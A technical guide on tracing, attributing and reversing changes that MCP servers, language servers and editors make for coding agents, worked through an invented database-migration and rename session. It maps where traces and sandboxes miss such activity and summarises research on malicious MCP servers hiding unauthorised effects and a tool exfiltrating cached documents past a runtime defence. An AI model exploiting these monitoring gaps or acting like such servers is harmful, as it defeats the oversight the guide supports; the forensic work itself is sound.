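# Logging, attributing and undoing what MCP servers and other tool backends change outside an agent's shell

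## Why a trace of the agent's shell misses what tool backends do

A coding agent, such as Claude Code or Codex CLI, is a program in which a language model works on software by reading files, running commands and calling tools. The agent process is the program that repeatedly sends text to the model, receives the model's next step and carries it out. It sends some steps to a shell, the command interpreter in which a person would type `git status`. It sends others as requests to a separate program, such as a database connector, a code analyser or a web service. A tool backend is any program that carries out a call for the agent in a process other than the shell.

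People who need to find out what an agent did often start with a trace of its shell. That trace can record every command the agent typed and still not show that a database table has a new column, because of how an operating system relates one process to another.

### Processes, their children and their tracers

On Linux, a process usually starts another program in two steps. It first calls `fork`, which duplicates the calling process (manual page *fork(2)*). The original is the parent and the copy is the child. The child has its own memory and process ID, but it inherits copies of the parent's open file descriptors, the numbered handles through which a process reads and writes files, pipes and network connections. The child then calls `execve`, which replaces the program it is running with a new one (Linux man-pages, *execve(2)*, 2026). The child's process ID and its parent's process ID stay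 the same (*credentials(7)*). So when someone types `ls`, the shell forks, and the copy becomes `ls` while keeping the shell as its parent.

A process tree consists of a process and all its descendants. A command such as `ps` shows the tree only as it is when the command runs. If a parent exits before its children, Linux assigns them a new parent, and the process table no longer shows which process started them. Getting the full ancestry therefore requires recording it as processes start.

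The best-known tracer on Linux, `strace`, intercepts a process's system calls, which are its requests to the kernel to open a file, start a program or send data over a network. It records each call's name, arguments and return value. The process where tracing begins is the trace root. According to *strace(1)*, the `-f` option also traces child processes as traced processes create them, and `-p` attaches to a process that is already running. The `-f` option does not pick up a child that existed before the tracer attached to its parent.

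The other common method uses eBPF, a Linux facility for running small checked programs inside the kernel. AgentSight, a monitor for AI agents, builds on it. An eBPF program can receive system calls and process creations from every process on the machine, which is far more than most people want to read, so they filter it. A typical filter keeps a list of process IDs, starting with the trace root and adding each new process that a listed process forks. This covers the same processes as `strace -f`. With eBPF, an operator can also add other processes to the list without attaching to each one, but only processes on the same machine.

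### MCP and language servers

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is an open standard that lets agents use tools other people have written. *Architecture* (2026), part of the official MCP specification, defines three roles. The host is the application that coordinates everything; for a coding agent, that is the agent process. The host creates one client for each server it uses, and each client runs inside the host and communicates with its server. The server is the program that offers the tools, and it can be a local process or a remote service.

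To use a tool, the client sends a `tools/call` message in JSON-RPC, a convention for writing a function call and its result as JSON text. An invented request to apply a database migration (a script that changes the structure of a database) could look like this, without the metadata that every real request carries:

```json
{"jsonrpc":"2.0","id":7,"method":"tools/call",
 "params":{"name":"apply_migration",
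           "arguments":{"file":"0042_add_archived_at.sql"}}}
```

And the reply:

```json
{"jsonrpc":"2.0","id":7,
 "result":{"resultType":"complete",
           "content":[{"type":"text","text":"Applied 1 migration."}],
           "isError":false}}
```

A shared `id` links each tool call to its reply. The Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) allows a reply to contain text, images, resource links, structured data and an error flag. A server's author can use these to describe what the call changed, but the format has no dedicated field for listing the files or rows it altered, so a server that returns a single sentence still conforms.

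MCP has two standard transports. In the stdio transport, the client launches the server as a subprocess and writes messages to its standard input, one per line, and the server answers on its standard output (Model Context Protocol, *stdio*, 2026). A stdio server is therefore normally a child of the agent process and a sibling of the shell, and in some products it runs outside the sandbox that confines the shell.

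In the Streamable HTTP transport, the client sends each request as an HTTP POST. The Model Context Protocol's *Streamable HTTP* (2026) describes the server as an independent process that can handle connections from many clients. It may run on a remote machine, or on the same laptop under a different parent process. The July 2026 revision removed sessions from the protocol. According to the Model Context Protocol's release post (2026), any request can now reach any instance of a server behind an ordinary load balancer, so two calls made a second apart may run on different machines. Developers can also write custom transports, and the Model Context Protocol's *Overview* (2026) mentions Unix domain sockets and TCP as possible channels. Knowing that a server is local therefore does not show which process started it.

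Language servers are older than MCP and separate from it. A language server analyses source code for an editor or an agent through the Language Server Protocol (LSP), which, like MCP, uses JSON-RPC. It can, for instance, find every use of a function and work out the edits needed to rename it. The editor or agent commonly starts the server as a subprocess and keeps it running, because reading a large project from scratch takes time.

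### An invented session

In this invented session, a developer asks a coding agent to rename the function `load_cfg` to `load_config` throughout a project, apply a migration that adds a column `archived_at` to the table `orders`, and open an issue in the team's tracker to tell colleagues about the change. The agent runs as process 4100. At startup, it launched a database MCP server over stdio (4150) and a language server (4160). It later started a shell (4210), where it runs the project's tests. An outside vendor runs the issue tracker's MCP server on its own machines.

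The database MCP server only passes SQL commands to a separate program, PostgreSQL. The operating system started PostgreSQL's main process (900) at boot.

| Program | Process | Started by | Part in the task | In a trace from 4210? | In a trace from 4100, begun at launch? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent process | 4100 | Developer's terminal | Sends the requests | No | Yes |
| Database MCP server | 4150 | 4100 | Passes the migration to PostgreSQL | No | Yes |
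| Language server | 4160 | 4100 | Works out the rename | No | Yes |
| Shell | 4210 | 4100 | Runs the tests | Yes | Yes |
| PostgreSQL | 900 | Operating system | Alters the table | No | No |
| Issue-tracker MCP server | On another machine | Vendor | Creates the issue | No | No |

Suppose the analyst has run `strace -f` on the shell since it started. This works for the tests because the shell forks a child for each command and `strace` follows it, so the log includes every file the tests opened.

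To run the migration, process 4100 writes a line into the pipe to 4150, which sends SQL over a socket to PostgreSQL. None of these processes descends from 4210, so the trace contains neither the request nor the change. If the agent had sent the request with a shell command such as `curl`, the trace would contain the request but still not the change. The request to open an issue also comes from 4100, so it is absent from the trace too. For the rename, the language server works out the edits and some program other than the shell writes them to disk. The trace may therefore show the tests reading source files whose new contents no traced process wrote.

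Moving the trace root up to the agent process helps under some conditions. If the analyst attaches with `-f -p 4100` after start-up but before the agent opens its shell, the tracer catches 4210 but misses 4150 and 4160, which already exist. The analyst can add those two to the command, since `-p` accepts several process IDs. Tracing 4150 without also following 4100 is fragile, because under the Model Context Protocol the client should restart a stdio server that exits unexpectedly, and the new process will have a different ID. A tracer that follows 4100 with `-f` catches the replacement.

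By default, `strace` also prints only the first 32 bytes of a string, according to *strace(1)*. If the client writes the fields in the order of the example above, those bytes are `{"jsonrpc":"2.0","id":7,"method"`, and the log cuts off just before the method's name. The `-s` option raises the limit, but it doesn't make requests to the issue tracker readable. The agent process encrypts an HTTPS request before handing it to the kernel, so `strace` records only the encrypted bytes.

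Even a well-configured trace from process 4100 stops at the socket to PostgreSQL. With the necessary privileges, the analyst could attach to process 900 and its children, but they serve all the database's clients, so the trace would mix the agent's migration with everyone else's work. The analyst has no process to attach to for the tracker.

### What a client sees of a call

Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *MCPShield*, give a compact description of what is missing. Their paper proposes a defence for agents that use untrustworthy MCP servers, and it models a tool call as four parts:

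C = ⟨d, x, y, τ⟩

The first part, d, describes the tool with its name, a prose explanation and a schema for its inputs. The input x is the set of arguments the agent supplies, and y is the output returned. The last part, τ, is the execution trajectory, which is what the tool actually did, such as the files it modified and the other services it called. The server takes d and x and produces (y, τ), but by default the client receives only y. The trajectory stays in the environment where the tool ran unless somebody adds auditing there. Zhou and colleagues consider such auditing typically feasible for servers that users host themselves. In the invented session, the developer could instrument process 4150 but has no such access to the vendor's tracker.

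For the migration, x is the file name `0042_add_archived_at.sql` and y is the sentence "Applied 1 migration." The trajectory includes the connection to PostgreSQL, the statement that altered `orders`, and anything else the script did. If the script also deleted an index, the reply would still be true.

Two kinds of log follow from this. A request record contains what the agent asked a tool backend to do (x) and what the backend answered (y), ideally with the d in force at the time. An effect record contains what the backend changed, whether files, processes, connections, or rows and objects in a service. It covers less than the trajectory τ, which also includes reads and failed attempts that changed nothing.

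Zhou and colleagues are mainly concerned with malicious servers, which can return a plausible result y while their trajectories contain operations that nobody authorised. They tested agents built on six language models against 76 such servers. Without the paper's defence, the agents withstood only about 10% of the attacks on average. The tests also included attacks that work through misleading descriptions and servers that turn hostile after a period of normal behaviour, so this figure doesn't measure concealed effects alone. But it suggests that agents judge a server poorly when they have little information beyond what the server itself reports.

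Even servers that report accurately can leave gaps in the record. Under the rules for stdio, if the client cancels the migration halfway, the server should stop work as soon as practical and must send no further messages about that request. The table may already have its new column, but no reply will report it. If process 4150 crashes after PostgreSQL commits the change but before the reply goes out, the client may retry against the new process. That leaves two request records for one migration, or for two if the script can run twice.

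A record of effects alone has the opposite problem, because it shows what changed but not why. PostgreSQL can log that a certain database account altered `orders` at 14:02, but not that a model chose to do so or which instruction the model was following. This is partly deliberate, since MCP's architecture keeps the full conversation with the host and gives servers only the context they need. The standard metadata in a request can include the client program's name and version, which would identify the agent to the database server but not the person using it. The reason for a change and the change itself are therefore in different programs, often with different owners, and somebody has to connect them. Trace context can help with this. It is a set of identifiers that travels with a request so that logs from separate programs can share a key.

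### Three questions about the session

Anyone who has to account for the invented session must first establish which source files, which parts of the database and which objects in the tracker changed. The agent's own summary is a starting point, but only an effect record from each of these places can confirm it.

We also need to know which request caused each change and on whose behalf. The agent may have added the column to `orders` during this session, or a colleague may have added it by hand ten minutes earlier. If the issue was created through a shared service account, its author field will not identify the developer.

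The rename is easy to undo if the project was under version control and nobody has edited the same files since. Dropping the `archived_at` column restores the old table structure, but it also deletes any data other programs have since written there. The developer can close the issue or perhaps delete it, but colleagues may already have read the notification and acted on it.

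## Finding where each tool call runs

To account for the invented session, an analyst needs a list of every program that could have changed something. A developer writing that list from memory would probably forget the language server, which the agent started on its own. Combining the agent's configuration with the process tree and the open sockets gives a more dependable list. The analyst should make it while the session is still running, before processes exit and connections close.

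The analyst should first check that the agent process runs on this machine. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, Codex cloud runs in containers that OpenAI manages. Claude Code's cloud sessions run in a virtual machine that Anthropic manages by default, according to Anthropic's *Choose a sandbox environment*. If a developer uses either service, the laptop has no agent process to inspect, and the steps below apply, if at all, to the provider's machine.

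### Reading the configuration

An MCP client needs either a command that starts a server or an address where one is listening. Codex stores these in `~/.codex/config.toml` and, for projects the user trusts, in a `.codex/config.toml` inside the project. According to OpenAI's *Model Context Protocol*, an entry with `command` describes a stdio server and an entry with `url` a Streamable HTTP server. For the invented session the file might contain:

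```toml
[mcp_servers.orders_db]
command = "example-postgres-mcp"
env = { DATABASE_URL = "postgresql://localhost:5432/shop" }

[mcp_servers.tracker]
url = "https://mcp.tracker.example/mcp"
bearer_token_env_var = "TRACKER_TOKEN"
```

These entries are good evidence of a server's transport but weaker evidence of its location. A `url` can point to `localhost`, as in OpenAI's example of a browser-control server at `http://localhost:3000/mcp`. In that case the backend is on the same machine, but another program started it. A `command` normally means a local process, but Codex's experimental setting `experimental_environment = "remote"` starts a stdio server through a remote executor where one is available.

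Some backends have no such entry. Codex plugins can bundle MCP servers, and the user's configuration can switch those on or off but doesn't contain the command that launches them. OpenAI also uses plugins to distribute apps (also called connectors), which give Codex access to external services. It's therefore worth typing `/mcp` inside the session to list the active servers. Sample output in Simplified Guide's *How to add the Sandbox MCP server to Codex* shows that `codex mcp get` with the `--json` option prints a server's transport, command and arguments. In Claude Code, the equivalent files are `.mcp.json` in the project's root directory and `~/.claude.json`, and `claude mcp list` prints the configured servers.

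The files may also have changed since the session began, possibly because the agent edited them. Anthropic warns that if a session can write to the places where Claude Code loads its configuration, it can leave behind MCP servers that run at the next launch. An analyst can detect such changes by copying the files before a session and comparing them afterwards.

### Finding the processes and connections

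The command `ps -eo pid,ppid,lstart,args --forest` prints each process with its parent, start time and command line. Shortened to the relevant lines, the output for the invented session could be:

```text
  PID  PPID  STARTED   COMMAND
  900     1  08:11:02  postgres
 4100  3980  13:40:15  agent
 4150  4100  13:40:16   \_ example-postgres-mcp
 4160  4100  13:40:17   \_ example-language-server
 4210  4100  13:52:40   \_ bash
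```

A launcher may sit between the agent and the server. If the configured command is `npx`, which fetches and runs JavaScript packages, the agent's child process is `npx` and the server runs further down the process tree. The agent itself may also have a launcher. Agent Safehouse's *OpenAI Codex CLI* (2026), a third-party analysis of the source code, describes the `codex` command as a thin Node.js program that starts the real agent, written in Rust, as a child process. Attaching `strace -f` to the Node.js process after start-up will miss the agent, because the Rust process started before `strace` attached.

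The socket list shows connections between processes, which the process tree leaves out. On Linux, `ss -tnp` shows TCP connections with the process that owns each, `ss -tlnp` shows the process listening on each port, and `ss -xp` covers Unix domain sockets. An ordinary user sees owners only for their own processes, so the analyst should run these commands as root. Here they would show a connection from process 4150 to port 5432, where process 900 is listening. Since process 900 started hours before the agent and has a different parent, PostgreSQL is an independent service.

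A single look at the sockets can miss a backend, because a connection such as the one to the tracker may last only for one request. Tracing the network calls with `strace -f -e trace=%network -p 4100 -p 4150` catches these short connections. Each `connect` call includes the destination address, even when the program encrypts everything it sends afterwards. That address may belong to a company proxy or a content delivery network that fronts thousands of sites, so the configured URL is usually the best clue for identifying the backend.

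### Six places where a call can run

The analyst can use this evidence to assign each backend to one of six locations: the agent process, a stdio subprocess, a container, a local service that was already running, a remote host, or the model provider's own systems.

Built-in tools often run inside the agent process. According to Anthropic, Claude Code's tools for reading and editing files and fetching web pages work this way. They have no process of their own, so they don't appear in the process tree. Process 4150 is a plain stdio subprocess, PostgreSQL is a service that was already running, and the tracker is on a remote host.

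If an agent launches an MCP server with `docker run -i` followed by an image name, the server doesn't descend from the agent's process, so it's easy to misjudge where it runs. The agent's child process is Docker's command-line client. The client asks the Docker daemon, a background service, to create the container, and a helper of the daemon starts the server there. The client then relays messages between the agent and the server over standard input and output. On a Linux machine running Docker Engine directly, the server appears in the host's process table under `containerd-shim`. On macOS, Docker Desktop runs containers in a virtual machine, so the host's process table doesn't list them.

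A model provider can also run a tool on its own systems and hand only the result to the agent. OpenAI says that Codex's web search, by default, returns results from an index OpenAI maintains instead of fetching live pages. A provider can also connect to MCP servers from its own systems. For example, a developer can add OpenAI's public documentation server, `https://developers.openai.com/mcp`, to Codex with `codex mcp add`, as OpenAI recommends, and requests then leave from the developer's machine. In OpenAI's Agents API, setting `connection_origin` to `service` for the same address makes OpenAI's systems open the connection. OpenAI's *Sandbox security* distinguishes these remote MCPs from executor MCPs, which connect from the user's environment. For a record of requests, where the connection starts matters more than the server's address, because the user's machine never sends the tool request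 when the provider connects.

### What each trace root shows

The table shows what a tracer can record about a call the agent makes directly, if tracing began before the agent started. "Whole machine" means an eBPF program that doesn't filter by process ID.

| Backend location | Trace root: shell | Trace root: agent process | Whole machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inside the agent process | Nothing | The tool's file and network activity | Same as from the agent process |
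| stdio subprocess | Nothing | Request, reply and the server's own activity | Same as from the agent process |
| Container started through Docker | Nothing | Request and reply, relayed by the Docker client | Also the server's activity, if it shares the host's kernel |
| Already running local service | Nothing | Request and reply, if unencrypted | Also the service's activity, mixed with its work for other clients |
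| Remote host | Nothing | A connection, normally encrypted | Same as from the agent process |
| Model provider | Nothing | Only the agent's encrypted traffic with the provider | Same as from the agent process |

The first column is the same in every row, which is why people describe MCP servers as invisible. A stdio server is invisible only to a trace of the shell. It descends from the agent process, so a trace that starts at that process at launch includes every file the server opens. Before accepting that a backend "doesn't show up in the trace", the analyst should ask which process the trace started from and when it began.

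A shell trace also misses some of the work that shell commands start. When the agent runs `docker compose up`, the trace contains the Docker client and its message to the daemon, but none of the work that the new containers do. Tracing the whole machine captures that work only if the containers share the host's kernel. A virtual machine has its own kernel, so an eBPF program on the host doesn't record the system calls inside it.

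For the invented session, suppose one analyst traced the shell from its start, a second traced process 4100 from its launch, a third attached to 4100 alone at 13:45 with `-f`, and a fourth recorded the whole machine from before 13:40. All four raised the limit on string length, and the local connection to PostgreSQL was unencrypted.

| Program | Location | Shell 4210 | 4100, from launch | 4100, from 13:45 | Whole machine |
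|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shell (4210) | Child of the agent | All commands | All commands | All commands | All commands |
| Built-in tools (4100) | Agent process | Nothing | File writes and connections | The same, after 13:45 | File writes and connections |
| Database MCP server (4150) | stdio subprocess | Nothing | Request, reply, SQL sent | Request and reply | Request, reply, SQL sent |
| Language server (4160) | stdio subprocess | Nothing | Requests, replies, files used | Requests and replies | Requests, replies, files used |
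| PostgreSQL (900) | Already running service | Nothing | What 4150 sent and received | Nothing | Also writes to the database's files |
| Issue-tracker MCP server | Remote host | Nothing | Encrypted connection | Encrypted connection | Encrypted connection |

The late trace is useful despite its gaps. It misses everything 4150 does but records the migration request, because 4100 sends it. This gives the analyst a fair record of the requests but no record of their effects.

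Even the whole-machine trace shows the migration only as PostgreSQL writing blocks to files with numeric names. A reader could hardly tell from those writes that `orders` had gained a column. Widening the trace covers more programs but doesn't make their activity easier to interpret.

### What the sandboxes cover

Coding agents often run their shell commands in a sandbox, a boundary enforced by the operating system that limits which files and network destinations a program can reach. A sandbox restricts activity rather than recording it, but its scope still belongs in the inventory because people may assume that it limits everything the agent can touch, or that its proxy's log lists every connection.

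In Claude Code the sandbox is off by default. When a user turns it on, it covers only shell commands and the processes they start, according to Anthropic. The built-in file and web tools follow permission rules instead, so a sandbox setting that denies reads of a file doesn't stop the Read tool from opening it. Local MCP servers, language servers and command hooks (commands that Claude Code runs automatically at set points in a session) run with the user's full access. In the invented session, processes 4150 and 4160 could therefore write anywhere the developer can.

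Some shell commands run outside the sandbox too. Users can exempt commands by pattern, and the agent may retry a blocked command outside the sandbox, subject to approval rules. If the sandbox can't start, for instance because a package is missing, Claude Code by default runs commands without it.

Anthropic's separate sandbox runtime, which it labels a beta research preview, has a wider scope. Launching the agent with `srt claude` sandboxes the whole Claude Code process, including its file tools, hooks and MCP servers. The runtime wraps the processes that descend from that launch, so PostgreSQL, which started at boot, remains outside. If the runtime's network rules let process 4150 reach port 5432, the migration still takes effect.

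Codex's documentation is less explicit about this than it used to be. An older Codex CLI README, preserved in a fork's copy of the change *Update README.md (#2564)*, stated that Codex executes trusted MCP tool calls outside the sandbox because such tools often need to connect to issue trackers, databases or messaging systems, and the sandbox would block them.

In July 2026, OpenAI's *Permissions* said that permission profiles govern sandboxed commands on the user's machine, while MCP servers and app connectors "use their own controls". This newer wording is compatible with the old statement but doesn't repeat it. The controls for servers and connectors include approvals, and according to OpenAI, Codex always requires approval for a call to a tool labelled as destructive. The server supplies that label, so a tool that wrongly lacks it may not trigger the prompt.

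Codex also differs from Claude Code in how it treats built-in tools. OpenAI's *Sandbox* describes a boundary that applies to Codex's own file operations as well as to the commands it starts. Codex also starts stdio servers, but the permissions documentation covers MCP servers separately, which suggests that OpenAI doesn't count them among those commands. It is safer to assume that a stdio server under Codex runs unsandboxed until a check on the machine shows otherwise.

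On Linux, both products use bubblewrap, a tool that gives the confined program its own view of the file system, called a mount namespace. A partial check is to run `readlink /proc/4100/ns/mnt /proc/4150/ns/mnt`, which prints the identifier of each process's mount namespace. If the two match, bubblewrap has not confined the server separately from the agent. The check isn't conclusive for Codex, which can fall back on Landlock, a kernel feature that restricts file access without creating a new namespace.

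### One server process for many calls

*Signed, Sealed, Leaked* (Aun, Alhartomi and colleagues, 2026), a paper on malicious code in signed MCP tools, describes local servers as ordinary processes that the host usually starts once and keeps alive for the whole session. One process therefore receives the input of every call to that server. An analyst used to shell traces, where a process ID comes close to identifying a single command, can easily misread the trace of such a server.

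Process 4150 started at 13:40:16. If the agent applied one migration at 14:02 and another at 14:20, a log of process starts contains only one event, more than twenty minutes before either call. An analyst who searches the log around 14:02 finds nothing and may conclude that no backend was involved. The analyst can catch this mistake by comparing the start time in `ps` with the times of the calls. A process that started before a call and is still running after it has probably served other calls too. Some servers also handle several requests at once, which makes it even harder to attribute an action to a single request.

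A server can keep data from one call and use it in a later one, so you can't always tell from a call's arguments what the server does during it. Aun and colleagues built a text-recognition tool that kept documents from earlier calls and added them to a later request, which it sent to a destination it was allowed to contact. In their running example, a salary sheet from one call leaves the machine together with an invoice from another. They tested the tool against seven configurations of MCPGuard-Dynamic, a runtime defence from Meta, and it did this in all three trials under each one. The tool was malicious by design, but an honest server with a cache or a queue can also act on old input.

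A long-lived process can also be running with settings that differ from its current configuration file. If the developer edits `config.toml` at 13:55, process 4150 may still be using the settings it received at 13:40. On Linux, `/proc/4150/cmdline` normally holds the arguments the process started with, and `/proc/4150/environ` holds its initial environment. The analyst should handle `environ` with care because it often contains passwords and access tokens.

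### Local servers that forward to other services

A stdio server may pass almost all of its work to an external service. The old Codex README assumed that MCP tools would often connect to such services, and the text-recognition tool of Aun and colleagues is a local process that sends its documents to a remote host. Bridge programs such as `mcp-remote` exist to let a client that expects a stdio server use one that is only available over HTTP.

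This can lead an analyst to wrongly mark the backend as local and fully recorded. The configuration has a `command`, the process tree shows the server as a child of the agent, and a trace from the agent's launch captures every system call the server makes. But the change happens in the service behind the server, and the trace records a second request, from the server to that service, rather than the change itself.

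An analyst can often recognize a forwarding server before tracing it. Its configuration often includes a web address, a database address or an access token, such as the `DATABASE_URL` set for 4150, and its process may hold an outgoing connection. A server that connects only on demand shows no connection until it is called, so the surest test is to make a harmless read-only call while tracing the server's network activity. A connection to port 5432 on the same machine suggests PostgreSQL, one to `/var/run/docker.sock` means that Docker will carry out the call, and one to a public address on port 443 points to a remote service. The test covers only the tool that the analyst called, and other tools on the same server may use different backends.

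It helps to give each backend two inventory entries, one for where the server runs and one for where its changes land. For the database server, these are "stdio subprocess, 4150" and "PostgreSQL, process 900". For the issue tracker, the first is "remote host" and the second is an assumption, because the vendor's MCP server may store issues in its own database or pass them to another company's system. No command on the developer's machine can show which, so the developer has to ask the vendor.

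## Language servers and editors that act for the agent

In the invented session, renaming `load_cfg` changes 14 source files. Under LSP, the language server (process 4160) works out the edits, and its client (the editor or agent that started it) usually writes them to disk. The server or a build tool it runs makes other changes, some of which have no matching request in any log.

### Who writes the files

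Version 3.16 of Microsoft's *Language Server Protocol Specification* defines three operations that lead to most changes. For a rename, the client sends `textDocument/rename` with a file, a position in it and the new name. The server replies with a `WorkspaceEdit`, a list of text replacements grouped by file, and the client applies them.

With `workspace/applyEdit` the request travels the other way. The server sends a `WorkspaceEdit` to the client, which applies it and replies whether it succeeded.

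With `workspace/executeCommand`, the client sends the name of a command and the server runs it. Microsoft expects that in most cases the server will build a `WorkspaceEdit` and send it to the client through `workspace/applyEdit`. But the server can also write files itself or start another program that writes them.

| Operation | Sent by | Process that writes | Content of the reply |
|---|---|---|---|
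| `textDocument/rename` | Client | Client | The list of edits, or null |
| `workspace/applyEdit` | Server | Client | Whether the client applied the edits |
| `workspace/executeCommand` | Client | Client, server or a program the server starts | Any value, or null |

Process 4100 started the language server, so it is the client and writes all 14 files. A trace from 4100 shows these writes under 4100 itself. Process 4160 only reads source files.

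The LSP client can be the agent process or another program. Claude Code starts language servers itself and gives the model an LSP tool for finding definitions, references and errors. Those operations only read code, so the model has to rename a function with ordinary file edits, and the agent's log contains those edits instead of a `WorkspaceEdit`. Serena, an open-source MCP server, starts its own language servers and offers a rename tool. It acts as the LSP client and writes the files, while the agent's log contains only a `tools/call`. Some editors, such as IntelliJ IDEA, have a built-in MCP server with a rename tool, and the editor makes the change when the agent calls it.

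### Reversing the rename from a log

Suppose process 4100 logged all its LSP messages. The server's reply to the rename, cut down to one file, could be:

```json
{"jsonrpc":"2.0","id":31,"result":{"documentChanges":[
  {"textDocument":{"uri":"file:///shop/jobs.py","version":7},
   "edits":[
    {"range":{"start":{"line":41,"character":6},
              "end":{"line":41,"character":14}},
     "newText":"load_config"},
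    {"range":{"start":{"line":41,"character":25},
              "end":{"line":41,"character":33}},
     "newText":"load_config"}]}]}}
```

The reply gives the position and new text of every edit, but not the text each edit replaces. To undo the rename exactly, the analyst has to recover the text of `jobs.py` at version 7.

The log can supply it if the client had the file open. When a client opens a document, it sends the server a `textDocument/didOpen` notification with the full text and a version number. After each change it sends `textDocument/didChange` with the new text and a higher version number. By replaying these notifications up to version 7, the analyst gets the file as it was just before the rename. Line 41, counting from zero, was:

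```python
retry(load_cfg, fallback=load_cfg)
```

All ranges in the reply refer to this old text, and the specification forbids them to overlap. Each edit therefore shifts the later ones by the difference in length between its new and old text. Treat the file as one long string and number the edits by position. If edit i replaces the characters from aᵢ to bᵢ with the new text nᵢ, its inverse puts the old text back over this range:

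from aᵢ + dᵢ to aᵢ + dᵢ + |nᵢ|, where dᵢ = Σⱼ₍ⱼ<ᵢ₎ (|nⱼ| − (bⱼ − aⱼ))

In the example, `load_config` is three characters longer than `load_cfg`. The first inverse edit covers characters 6 to 17 of the line, and the second covers 28 to 39. Version 3.16 counts characters in UTF-16 code units, and an emoji usually takes two. A script that counts an emoji as one character will therefore edit the wrong part of the line. Later versions let the client and server agree on another encoding when they connect, so the log should include their opening messages.

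For files the client hadn't opened, the server can give the version as `null`, which means the copy on disk is authoritative. Suppose this applies to 11 of the 14 files. According to Microsoft, a client must send `textDocument/didOpen` before it changes a document. If process 4100 does this for each of the 11 files, their old text appears in the log just after the server's reply. A simpler client may rewrite the files directly on disk, in which case the old text has to come from version control or a filesystem snapshot. Assuming the old text was always `load_cfg` is risky because a server may also adjust import lines, or insert only the letters that differ.

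The rename reply is also only a proposal, and LSP has no message for the client to confirm that it applied the edits. For an open file, a matching `textDocument/didChange` shows that the client changed its copy in memory, and a later `textDocument/didSave` shows that it saved the file. If an edit fails partway, some clients apply none of the edits, some stop and keep the earlier ones, and some try to undo the earlier ones but may not succeed. A client can declare which of these it does in its `initialize` message.

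The `WorkspaceEdit` in a language server's reply can create, rename and delete files as well as edit text. Go's source code shows that its language server, gopls, includes file renames in a rename reply. The analyst can undo a file rename by swapping the two paths, provided the rename didn't overwrite anything. A deletion includes only the path, so the analyst has to get the deleted content from somewhere else.

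Before applying the inverse, a script should check that each range still contains the new text. If someone has added a line above line 41 since the rename, the positions are wrong.

### Commands whose replies list nothing

If the agent instead asks gopls to tidy a Go project's dependencies, the client sends `workspace/executeCommand` with the command `gopls.tidy` and the location of the project's `go.mod`, the file that lists the dependencies. The server runs `go mod tidy`, which can add and remove entries in `go.mod` and in `go.sum`, the file of checksums. The protocol allows a reply of `null`, which doesn't show whether either file changed. A command's result can still be any value in go.lsp.dev, a library with types generated from the newer version 3.18 of the protocol.

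Commands in gopls also differ in how their changes reach the disk. According to Go, `gopls.add_import` sends its edit back through `workspace/applyEdit`, so the client writes the file and a log of LSP messages contains the edit. Other commands run `go mod vendor`, update `go.sum` or upgrade a dependency. Go's one-line descriptions of these commands don't identify the process that writes the file. If the log shows a `workspace/applyEdit` request for `go.mod` after the command, the client was asked to make the change. Otherwise, gopls or the `go` program it started probably made the change, but only a record of file writes can confirm it.

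Even when the edit comes back to the client, the `workspace/applyEdit` request has its own ID and no field for the ID of the command that led to it. The analyst has to infer the connection from timing, which is harder if two commands overlap.

The meaning of a command can also change between releases. Go warned that these interfaces weren't stable, and Go (2024) later deleted their public documentation. The server's reply to `initialize` can include its name and version, which the analyst can use to find the matching source code and read what the command did.

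### Effects that no request names

A language server for a compiled language often has to run parts of a project to analyze it. In Rust, build scripts run before compilation, and procedural macros run during compilation to generate more code. Both can do anything the developer's account can, including deleting files in the home directory. rust-analyzer's *Security*, part of the manual for the main Rust language server, states that the server runs both by default and treats all code as trusted. It adds that a project's own settings can replace the Rust compiler with an arbitrary program.

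Other tools behave this way too. JetBrains' *Project security* lists build scripts and procedural macros among the code that its Rust editor, RustRover, may run when someone opens a project. RustRover first asks the user whether to trust the project.

If the invented project were written in Rust, its build scripts could run soon after process 4160 started at 13:40:17, possibly before the agent had sent any request about the code. The request log would contain no mention of the scripts or the files they wrote. In a trace from 4100, the scripts would appear as descendants of 4160.

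Saving a file can cause a language server to write other files. When its client reports a save, rust-analyzer by default runs `cargo check`, which compiles enough of the project to find errors and writes the results to a build directory, usually `target`. The client's message records only the save. Build directories are normally on Git's ignore list, so `git status` doesn't show these changes either.

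Importing a Java project can run code outside the agent's process tree. The Eclipse JDT Language Server, which many editors use for Java, imports a Maven or Gradle project before analysing it. For Gradle, it runs the project's build scripts in a Gradle daemon, a background process that stays alive between builds. If a daemon is still running from the developer's earlier build, the server may reuse it, and a trace that starts at the agent process then misses the files the scripts write.

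Working in an editor could similarly change a Go project's dependency file, `go.mod`, without the developer's knowledge. Version 0.4.0 of gopls began using an alternate `go.mod`, made possible by a new option in Go 1.14 (Ardan Labs, 2020). With the alternate file, gopls can suggest a change and let the developer decide whether to make it. Someone investigating an unexplained change to `go.mod` should therefore check which version of gopls was running.

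The developer may also have the project open in an editor, which normally runs a separate copy of the language server. When the agent changes a file on disk, the editor can report this to its own server with `workspace/didChangeWatchedFiles`, and that server may reload the project or run its build scripts. This work runs under the editor, even though the agent's edit triggered it. The notification gives the file's path and whether it was created, changed or deleted, but not which program changed it.

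### Editors that write for the agent

The Agent Client Protocol (ACP) connects coding agents to editors. Schmid's *The Agent Client Protocol Overview* explains that the editor is the client, which runs a local agent as a subprocess and exchanges JSON-RPC messages with it over standard input and output. The agent can also send the editor requests, such as `fs/write_text_file` to write a file and `terminal/create` to run a command.

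Agent Client Protocol's *File System* makes the editor responsible for performing and checking file operations. The editor is also responsible for running processes. Agent Client Protocol's *agent-client-protocol 0.3.0*, the documentation of a Rust library, describes `terminal/create` as a method that the client (here, the editor) implements to run a command in a new terminal and return an ID. The agent can use this ID to read the output, wait for the command to finish or kill it.

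Suppose the developer had started the invented session from an editor with process ID 3700, and the agent used ACP for its files and tests. The agent process would send the requests, but the editor would write the files and start the test commands. A trace from the agent process would show only messages sent through a pipe. To record the file writes and test commands, the analyst would have to start the trace at the editor.

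The editor may be working on a different machine from the agent. Pydantic, whose agent library supports ACP, distinguishes tools that use the agent machine's disk from tools that go through the editor. If the editor is remote or runs in a container, the tools that go through it act on the machine where the code is.

A write request contains the path and the complete new text:

```json
{"jsonrpc":"2.0","id":12,"method":"fs/write_text_file",
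 "params":{"sessionId":"sess_01","path":"/shop/settings.py",
           "content":"ARCHIVE = True\n"}}
```

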